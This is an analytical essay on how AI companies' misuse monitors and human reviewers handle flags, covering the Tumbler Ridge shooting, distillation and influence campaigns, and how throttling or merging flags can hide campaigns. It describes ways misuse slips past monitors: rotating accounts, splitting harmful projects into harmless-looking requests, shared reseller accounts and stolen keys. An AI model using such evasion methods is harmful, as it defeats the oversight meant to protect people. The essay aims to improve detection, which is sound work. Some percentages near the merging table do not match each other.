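Campaigns that span several customers are harder to combine into one case. If a group steals passwords from three companies and uses all three accounts, each company's reviewers see only the activity on their own account. OpenAI might receive three alerts with little to connect them beyond a category and a severity. An automated system could perhaps connect them by comparing activity between customers, but neither AI company says its system does this.

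## Where do warnings get lost once people are reviewing them?

Every system described so far sends some of its flags to a human reviewer. If the main obstacle is volume, throttling should help, because reviewers with fewer flags can reach the important ones sooner and read them more carefully. But reviewers can also read a warning in time and decide not to pass it on, as happened at OpenAI eight months before a mass shooting in Canada.

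### People miss what they rarely see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Warnings get lost partly because people who almost never find anything get used to answering "no". In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, volunteers could still tell them from other objects just as well, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Several attempts to correct this failed. Short practice sessions worked if targets were common in them and volunteers learned after each answer whether it was right.

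Some misses are slips by people who have fallen into a rhythm. Fleck and Mitroff (*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, 2007) reported that volunteers rarely missed rare targets when they could go back and correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people still often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves.

The effect also appears in security work. For *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave each participant 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and they were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Everybody had the same number of emails, so a heavier workload can't explain the difference. (At 1%, each person saw only three attacks, which makes the exact size of the effect uncertain.)

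A long queue can do harm even if there are enough people to read all of it. At the invented company from the first section, 0.9% of the single detector's flags were true, compared with about 8.5% for the two-stage monitor in the last section. Suppose reviewers missed 30% of the true flags in the first case and 16% in the second, as Wolfe's volunteers did when targets were roughly that common. They would catch more true flags with the two-stage monitor (782 of 931) than with the single detector (665 of 950), even though the two-stage monitor sends them slightly fewer.

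I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, since glancing at a picture is very different from spending five minutes on a conversation.

 The direction is more believable, and it favours any filter that removes mainly false flags.

Suppressing repeat flags can lower the share of true flags that reviewers see. Suppose a queue has 1,000 flags, with 50 true ones from one attacker's account and one false flag from each of 950 other users. If the system keeps only one flag per account, one true flag and all 950 false ones get through, and the share of true flags drops from 5% to about 0.1%.

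SOC analysts disagree about how much false alarms matter. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. Participants said that false alarms were very common and had to be checked by hand, but they attributed most of them to benign triggers, the correct but harmless alerts that also dominated at the Illinois centre. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. These interviewees did not consider false positives a major issue and complained more about poor visibility into the networks they were supposed to protect. Both sets of interviews show what frustrates people, which may not be what makes them miss attacks.

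### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Associated Press reported that the dead included a teaching assistant and five students aged 12 to 13. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained how the company had handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but didn't refer it. For a referral, OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had seen no "credible and imminent planning".

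According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention this disagreement.

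After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back hadn't detected this user. OpenAI then gave the second account to the police.

| Stage | What happened | Would a shorter queue have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of the first account | The automated system flagged it | No, the flag was raised |
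| Human review | Staff read the messages and debated them | No, the flag reached people |
| Police referral | OpenAI judged that the case fell below its threshold | Probably not |
| Detection of the second account | OpenAI found it only after the attack | Unknown |

The case is therefore poor evidence either that throttling is dangerous or that it would help. The warning about the first account reached people, and a dozen of them discussed one user, which doesn't suggest that reviewers lacked time to read the messages. Volume could still have mattered indirectly if OpenAI had set a high threshold to keep referrals manageable, but O'Leary gives users' privacy as the competing concern and doesn't mention workload.

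The second account is harder to assess. It may not have triggered a flag, a flag may have gone unread, or a reviewer may have read one without knowing about the earlier ban and treated it as a first offence. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which of these happened, and only an unread flag would point to a problem with alert volume. The company promised to review the thresholds of its automated detectors periodically and to get better at recognising returning users.

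### The referral threshold

OpenAI has since adopted the more flexible criteria described in the last section, which don't require a user to name a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account under the new criteria.

OpenAI may have been using the new referral criteria before the attack, since O'Leary wrote that it had started working on them with outside experts "several months ago". If so, the company had a closed case on file that now qualified for referral. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of old bans. Such a review could have started with the cases staff had already argued about, which would have been a far shorter list than the daily queue. Without a review, a mistaken decision stays in place after the reason for it has gone, much as it can with Splunk's option to suppress alerts that resemble an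 earlier false positive.

It is impossible to tell from public information whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said that OpenAI had had the opportunity to prevent it (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The attacker had a history of mental health contacts with the police. That may count in favour of a lower threshold for referral, because police could have combined OpenAI's information with their own, while OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations.

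The argument against a lower threshold is again the base-rate problem, with the police now reviewing the cases. If, to use an invented figure, one in 1,000 people who describe violence in this way goes on to attack somebody, referring all of them means 999 unnecessary referrals for each attacker. Each referral exposes somebody's private conversations and may bring officers to their home. A company would need the real figure to choose its threshold sensibly.

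A referral can also lose information on its way to the police. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man, who denies guilt, was released in August 2026 after 54 days in custody. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators would have found it harder to tell whether he was planning a crime or making up a story with ChatGPT.

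### Courts and regulators

The British Columbia government, victims' families, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. The province alleges that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that the new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims. In September, OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss the suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

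A federal judge in California ruled on 3 December that OpenAI couldn't keep all the attacker's chat logs secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives 8 December as the release date, with conversations about weapons and explosives held back for now. The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent, but it identifies ChatGPT's replies to the attacker as a central issue, so the lawsuits are about more than the decision not to call the police.

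The logs should show what the monitors had to work with, but not necessarily which messages the monitors flagged or who read the flags. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records for that. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging that order, according to the Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

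Canadian regulators have also criticised OpenAI over privacy. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* covers a joint investigation by four privacy watchdogs. The investigation grew out of a complaint about ChatGPT that the federal commissioner took up in 2023, long before the shooting, and it doesn't settle when a company should report a user.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

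### What 200 referrals reveal about workload

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is the best public number on what its reviewers pass on, but it is almost no help in estimating how many cases they assess. If one case in 100 led to a referral, staff assessed about 20,000 cases in the quarter, which two or three people could have done at five minutes per case. If one in 10,000 did, staff assessed about two million, which would have taken more than 220 people at the same pace.

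The figure also can't show what the new criteria changed, because OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter. The company didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or how many concerned a threat to a particular person. It has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to any particular statistics. The first report is due in early 2027 and is due to cover the second half of 2026.

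Other descriptions suggest that the review team is small. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says "a small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others and can ban those users. The Pulitzer Center story about reviewers who can't keep up says they have "millions of ChatGPT messages" to review, and according to its headline, they read the darkest chats "too late to help". The story is the most direct public evidence that volume is a problem at OpenAI. It suggests a different failure from the one in June 2025, when staff saw the messages months before the attack.

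OpenAI is also adding responses that don't have to wait for a reviewer. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These alerts may be useful in cases that fall short of a police referral. Ending a chat or pausing an account has the same weakness as a ban, though, because the user may open another account.

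### From message to police report

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises news reports of two cases at Anthropic that give some idea of how long a warning can take. In one, on a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, nearly four days later, and banned the account. The user told The San Francisco Standard, which had obtained the police report, that it was a joke. Police had made no arrest by early September.

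About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude early on a Saturday morning that she would attack a sheriff's office. Some 20 hours later, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers read them because they were so severe, and the company told the police, who arrested her. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

A backlog could produce a delay like the four-day one in San Francisco. Suppose 1,000 flags arrive every day and reviewers can read 900. After 30 days, 3,000 flags are waiting, and if reviewers take them in order, a new one waits more than three days. But a team that doesn't work weekends could cause most of a four-day delay without any backlog, and so could a team that reads the message immediately but takes days to decide whether it is serious. Anthropic called the San Francisco case "our safeguards process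 working as intended". To identify the cause of the delay, we would need to know when the monitor raised the flag, when a person first opened it and when somebody decided to call the police.

If a backlog was to blame, throttling would have shortened the wait, and so would reading the most severe flags first, as Anthropic's reviewers apparently did in Florida. But when the team can't keep up, sorting by severity means the 100 flags a day that nobody has time for are always the least severe, and reviewers may never read them. Flags on a user who describes violence in vague terms over several days could easily be among them.

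Outsiders know even less about who makes these decisions at other companies. Brinsa describes a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who read the public documents of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta. They also asked the companies' models who sends a conversation to a reviewer and who decides to involve the police. The documents contained very little about who handles a threat. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 answered that human moderators automatically receive threats of violence and review them in real time, but the terms for a preview of the ERNIE chatbot allow, and do not require, the operator to review conversations. Other companies can run Meta's Llama models on their own computers, and those companies then decide whether anybody reads the flags.

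## What do misuse campaigns look like in the flags?

The violent threats in the last section each came from one person. Fraud, propaganda and hacking are more often organised, and a campaign can produce hundreds of flags on one account, a few flags on each of many accounts, or hardly any flags at all. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on campaigns they have shut down. The reports cover what the users did and sometimes how investigators found them, but not how many flags each campaign raised, so we have to infer the flags from the activity.

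### One busy account

Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, which ran them all with a single Claude account. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were original, and others were real news stories that Claude rewrote with a political slant that depended on who was paying. Every prompt specified the same output format, including the number of links in each article.

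If a monitor had flagged one article in ten, this account would have had about 890 flags. Reviewers could have missed nearly all of them and still found the campaign, because anyone who opened the account would have seen the rest. But they would still have needed a rough count, because a single rewritten article looks like ordinary newsroom work, while thousands of them for 70 supposedly independent sites do not.

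Some of the evidence was outside Claude. The sites all shared the same hosting, and on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found the account through its investigations into influence operations in the region. It doesn't say what prompted those investigations or how long the account had been active, but it was probably months, since the agency registered the sites in mid-2025 and Anthropic's report covers campaigns it disrupted from December onwards.

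A busy account can also have many users. Another Claude account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unconnected customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. Anthropic's filters didn't block this work, which could help people either weaken or strengthen such viruses. If the filters had flagged it, a limit of one flag per account per day could have held that flag back if another customer had already triggered one that day.

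Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist hacked European political parties and media organisations. The campaign lasted a month and used AI only through stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Any flags would have appeared on innocent customers' accounts, mixed in with their normal traffic.

### One campaign on many accounts

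One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news in support of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The resulting videos targeted rural viewers with limited literacy. A program sent Claude requests for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 false stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which comes to about 100 batches, or three to four per account.

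Even a monitor that flagged every batch would therefore have raised only three or four flags on a typical account, too few to reach a threshold of, say, ten. Across all 29 accounts, it would have raised about 100 flags with nearly the same content. Anthropic lists the program and the batch format among the campaign's identifying marks, which suggests that they helped to connect the accounts, but it doesn't say so directly. It also gives no dates, and says only that it found the case through internal investigations.

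### The distillation campaigns

Some campaigns have used thousands of accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude without permission.

Anthropic puts the total at about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't give start dates or say how many accounts each lab used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations, which outsiders can't check against Anthropic's records.

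Many of the individual requests would have looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which many ordinary customers might also ask for. Such prompts became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic identified the labs through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it doesn't say what it noticed first.

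The later campaigns in Anthropic's September report varied enormously in how heavily they used each account:

| Lab | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

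The last column is an average, and some accounts were surely busier than others. A count of messages might have exposed Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's averaged six requests a day, which is normal for a person. The requests themselves often looked normal too, because Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. A queue that kept only the busiest accounts or the most alarming messages could have missed Moonshot's campaign completely, although it used more accounts than any other in the table.

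Banning the accounts didn't end these campaigns. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Investigators need details of the old accounts to recognise the new ones, and they may lose those details if a throttle doesn't store the flags it holds back.

### A few quiet requests

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that covered five of the plan's six themes. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

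The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit other status reports, which described a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. All of these requests came from one ChatGPT account. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests the user made, how long the account had been active or what first drew attention to it.

A monitor would most likely flag the refused request, because editing a status report looks like office work. A reviewer who dismissed the refusal because ChatGPT had prevented the harm would have closed the case two weeks before the more revealing request arrived. A suppression window of a few hours wouldn't have hidden either request. A cap on the whole queue or a ranking by number of flags is a greater danger for a case like this, because an account with one or two flags about paperwork would compete with accounts that have hundreds.

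Other campaigns have left similar traces. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers internal reporting in both the Russian and the Iranian campaign. The Russians also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Monitoring ChatGPT conversations could not have flagged that work.

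A single flag can lead reviewers to a much larger operation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The filter stopped every related exchange, but staff still investigated because a military institute was going to do the work. They found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days after being banned. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts were involved.

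This flag resembles the lone bitcoin-mining alert at the Illinois centre, except that the software had already prevented the immediate harm. A company that wanted to shorten its queue might well start by dropping flags on requests it has already blocked. Doing so in this case would have removed the only reported starting point for the investigation.

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Decomposition means splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. It can be deliberate, but large projects also break up naturally into small tasks. Either way, a monitor that checks one message at a time may raise few flags.

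Suppose a monitor flags 90% of openly harmful requests but only 2% of the harmless-looking pieces. If somebody splits a project into 20 pieces and the monitor judges each one independently, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A project like this has only about a 6% chance of raising two or more flags, so a rule that waits for a second flag would miss nearly all such projects. When there is a flag, the first one comes on average at about the tenth of the 20 requests, when half the work is already done. That flag will probably also look weak, because the reviewer sees one ordinary request and has no particular reason to read the other 19.

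In one of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian user built malware and fake login pages to spy on people inside Iran, using free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the work was requested as separate web-development tasks. Anthropic gives no dates and doesn't say what it noticed first or how it linked the accounts.

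The few flags from such a project may also fall into different categories. A fake login page could set off a fraud monitor, while a tool that records keystrokes could set off a malware monitor. Reviewers might send these flags to different teams, and a system that groups flags only by rule would never put them together.

In the case of a Russian procurement manager's account, the stronger evidence came late. The manager used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic describes each request as "individually mundane". Claude also helped the manager write briefings for a director, and these made the purpose much clearer by openly describing the purchases as a way round European trade controls. A long suppression window opened by earlier, weaker flags could have hidden a flag on those briefings.

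Summaries of a whole account can reveal a project like the procurement manager's, but the Iranian user's work was spread over many accounts. Even when the work is all on one account, the missing context may be outside the conversations. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The apps advertised these people as real and charged users for messages. But the instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any exchange.

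### Separate actors with similar flags

Two campaigns can look so similar that a monitoring system merges them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Both groups used prompts in simplified Chinese to produce short English comments and images about American technology policy. The comments and images then appeared on X.

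The group OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon" blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills and probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. A second group, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American tariffs and used terms typical of China's public security system. OpenAI doesn't give the number of accounts in either group, how long they were active or what first drew attention to them, so we can't tell how much their activity overlapped in time. OpenAI linked "Tech and Tariffs" to a wider network on X, partly because accounts there reposted each other and commented on the same post within hours.

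If software had merged flags from the two groups because of their language and subject, a reviewer might have banned one group and assumed the case was closed. Grouping by target could cause the same confusion. "Data Center Bandwagon" tried to generate insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. The account holder behind the earlier campaign against Takaichi also described efforts to harass Li, and Anthropic found a municipal police unit that used Claude to monitor Li's account. These users shared a target but may not have known about each other.

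Merging can also be partly right. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that shared no code or staff but were building tools for the same state surveillance system. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts, while the other built a browser extension that secretly collected people's identities. Putting both units in one case would make sense if reviewers could still see that they were separate. Anthropic doesn't say how long the accounts were active or how it found them.

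Technical links can be misleading too. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several labs bought access through the same resellers. In Kenya, one person used the same template to write fake grassroots political posts and to advertise shops. Software that grouped flags by wording could file the political campaign under marketing.

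### The patterns side by side

The entries for flags in this table are estimates based on the reported activity.

| Pattern | Flags per account | Accounts | Time span | Variety of flag types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites run from one account | Many | 1 | Probably months | Low |
| Reseller's shared account | Many, from unrelated people | 1 | Days | High |
| Fake news from rotated accounts | A handful | 29 | Not given | Low |
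| Distillation | From almost none to hundreds a day | Hundreds to thousands | Days to months | Low |
| Status reports on covert campaigns | One or two | 1 | At least two weeks | Low |
| Blocked virus research request | One or a few | Not given | Not given | Low |
| Malware built in pieces | Few, weak or late | At least 16 | Not given | High |
| Two Chinese groups with similar themes | Unknown | Not given | Not given | Low, with much overlap between groups |

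No single number captures all of these campaigns. Counting flags per account picks out the fake news sites but misses the status reports. Counting similar messages across accounts would help with the rotated accounts, but it could merge the two Chinese groups.

### The campaigns nobody caught

These reports cover only campaigns that somebody noticed. Anthropic also warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Larger samples are also limited to misuse that was detected. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through its own automated safeguards and investigations.

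Quiet campaigns, which produce few flags, are probably under-represented in companies' records. Suppose there are 100 noisy campaigns and 100 quiet ones, and a company catches 80% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. Its records will contain 80 noisy campaigns and 10 quiet ones. Anyone who designed a throttle around those records would conclude that nearly nine in ten campaigns produce so many flags that losing some would do little harm.

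It is also unclear from the reports how much automated flags contribute. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public information as sources of cases. Two of the nine influence operations in the September report were found through outside tips, one of them from OpenAI. Anthropic credits two more to its "internal detections" and the other five to investigations, without saying what prompted those investigations. OpenAI began investigating a Russian account that was writing propaganda about Africa after a lead from Meta. For the cases that began with tips, the reports don't specify whether the monitors had raised no flags or nobody had acted on them.

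This makes it hard to learn from experience whether a throttle is safe. If it hides quiet campaigns, investigators will find fewer of them, and the company may take the shorter list as a sign that nothing is missing. Searches that don't start from flags can partly correct this mistake. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. But the search covered only users Anthropic could already connect to those institutions.

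## Which flags can be merged without hiding a campaign?

No single merging rule would suit all the campaigns in the last section, because their traces were too different. A company still has to choose a rule. The ones it can borrow come from security operations, where alerts differ from AI misuse flags in several ways that affect merging.

### How AI flags differ from SOC alerts

SOCs and AI companies both have long queues, and one noisy source can take up much of them. Attackers in both settings also work in several steps, so an early warning may make sense only next to a later one. Counting related alerts and the different rules they set off should therefore help with AI flags too, though Uetz and colleagues tested these signals only on SOC alerts.

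The biggest difference is whom the alert identifies. A SOC alert usually identifies the possible victim, which is one of the organisation's own machines. The team has a list of those machines, and an attacker can't add a thousand new ones to it. The team also knows which machines matter most, so it can give extra weight to alerts about, for example, a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a whole Windows network.

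A misuse flag identifies the suspect's account, but the suspect can open more. Anthropic found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new ones replacing those the company banned. The nearest equivalent in a security operations centre (SOC) is an attack's source address, which flooding programs could randomise to get past a suppression key.

Misuse flags also differ from many SOC alerts because they depend on what the text means. Many SOC rules look for a fixed pattern, such as ten wrong passwords in a minute, so two alerts from the same rule on one machine probably come from the same kind of event. Two misuse flags with the same label can have little in common, since a fraud classifier might flag a romance scam, a forged invoice and a novelist's question about either.

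Mistakes also do more harm, because the suspect is a customer. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at a company called Belo without saying what Belo had done wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo got its access back after 15 hours, and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident because of the disruption.

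Even a ban unrelated to AI misuse can make customers nervous. When Google wrongly suspended a developer's account in November 2026, other developers asked whether it was safe to use Gemini, Google's AI model, on their main accounts. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google attributed the mistake to its systems for detecting hijacked accounts.

Finally, an AI company may have fewer records to review, because some business customers have a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. According to Anthropic, the platform behind the chikungunya research in the last section used such a service to hide what its users were asking. If a flag arrives without the conversation that triggered it, the company can merge it with others only by details such as the account, the category and the time.

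### One day with 10,000 flags

An invented day shows how merging can backfire. Suppose an AI company's monitors raise these flags:

| Source | Accounts | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| A spammer | 1 | 4,000 |
| Campaign 1, a large fraud ring | 300 | 600 |
| Campaign 2, a fraud aimed at one hospital | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless users | 5,000 | 5,397 |

Both campaigns are in the fraud category. Reviewers have time to read 200 items, which they choose at random. They find a campaign if they read at least one of its flags.

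Without merging, each flag has a 2% chance of review. The chance that reviewers read at least one of campaign 2's three flags is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

Reviewers will read about 12 of campaign 1's flags, so they will almost certainly find it. But they will also spend about 80 of their 200 reviews on the spammer.

Merging all the flags on each account leaves 5,302 cases and lowers campaign 2's chance of review to 200 in 5,302, or 3.8%. The chance falls because the queue shrinks by a factor of only 1.9, while campaign 2 goes from three entries to one. With random review, this kind of merging raises the chance for an account with one flag from 2% to 3.8% and lowers it for an account with two or more.

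Reviewers are still almost certain to see campaign 1 at this point because it has 300 separate cases. Now suppose the company works out that those 300 accounts belong to one fraud ring and merges them too. This leaves 5,003 cases, and the chance that reviewers see campaign 1 drops to 4%, because the company treats the ring as one case among thousands despite having learned something important about it.

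Merging by harm category would be worse for campaign 2. If the company passed on only the first fraud flag of the day, the chance that it came from campaign 2 would be at most 3 in 603, or 0.5%. If it instead put all the fraud flags into one readable case, a reviewer who read 20 at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding campaign 2. The reviewer might well stop sooner after reading several similar messages from the fraud ring.

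### Handling obvious repeats automatically

The example also shows the best argument for throttling, which is that nobody needs to read 4,000 copies of the same advert. If software can recognise the spam and deal with the account, 6,000 flags remain and campaign 2's chance rises to 9.7%.

| Method, with random review | Items in the queue | Chance of finding campaign 1 | Chance of finding campaign 2 |
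|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 10,000 | Almost certain | 5.9% |
| One case per account | 5,302 | Almost certain | 3.8% |
| One case per account, with campaign 1 linked | 5,003 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Spam handled automatically, nothing else merged | 6,000 | Almost certain | 9.7% |

Removing the spam would raise Campaign 2's chance of being caught from 5.5% to 8.2%, even if reviewers missed more of the true flags they read. True flags would make up 10% of the remaining flags, down from 46%, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The 8.2% assumes that reviewers would miss 16% of true flags instead of 7%, as Wolfe's volunteers did at about those two proportions of targets.

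The best argument against throttling is that the company may be wrong about what it is removing. If the spammer's account belonged to a reseller, like the one in the last section, three of its 4,000 flags could come from another customer's questions about a dangerous virus. Reviewers who saw one randomly chosen flag would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing one of those three. They would probably ban the account for spam and never learn about the virus questions.

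A suppression key that combines account and harm category would avoid this, since the first virus flag would never be suppressed. It would also add little review work. On the invented day, it would add at most 397 cases, even if every repeated false flag were in a new category, and campaign 2's chance would be at least 3.5%.

Unless the company separately audits the suppressed flags, it might also never discover its mistake and correct the rule that suppressed them. So automatic handling is easiest to defend for exact or nearly exact repeats, where software can check that nothing else has changed.

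### Ranking cases by more than size

Reviewers missed the linked fraud ring because they chose cases at random. If each case shows its number of flags and reviewers start with the highest count, they will open the spammer's case first and campaign 1's second.

Campaign 2's case would also rank high. Only 397 of the false flags are repeats, so at most 198 harmless accounts can have three or more flags. If the repeats are spread randomly across accounts, only about 15 will have that many, and campaign 2's case will be roughly in the top 20.

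This depends on harmless users rarely getting more than one flag, which is unlikely at a real company. Suppose 250 of them are businesses that each send 5,000 messages a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, each business would get about five false flags a day. Even if the total number of false flags stayed the same, all 250 businesses would rank above campaign 2. The campaign would be 253rd in the queue, and reviewers read only the first 200 cases.

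If campaign 2 raised three flags a day for a month, random review with a 4% chance of finding it each day would have a 71% chance over the month. Ranking by size alone would never find it as long as the 250 businesses each kept getting five flags a day.

The variety of rules a user triggers could help decide which flags to merge, because a firm's five false flags may all come from one rule that misreads its product, while a fraud scheme might trigger separate rules for a forged invoice and a fake login page. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested a similar idea on simulated users who had split a harmful project across separate sessions with an AI model. One detector picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and had a language model judge them. The paper's own system, also called Magnet, instead kept a checklist of the components that known kinds of attack require.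 A language model ticked off each component that appeared in any session, and Magnet flagged the user once enough were ticked.

The researchers then added copies of one harmful session to each user's history. With 25 copies, the share of attacks that the 20-message detector caught fell from 59% to 43%. Magnet's share fell less, from 73% to 66%, because a repeated session meets no new criteria. The 20-message detector did no worse with up to 15 copies, then dropped sharply at 20. Each figure is based on only 100 attacks, but the result supports merging repeats into one entry on a short list, which leaves the other entries for different evidence.

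Magnet doesn't account for how often something happens, so it would be poor at finding a content farm or a distillation campaign. It also needs experts to list the components in advance. A company would probably want both the count and the variety for each case, as the SOC results also suggest.

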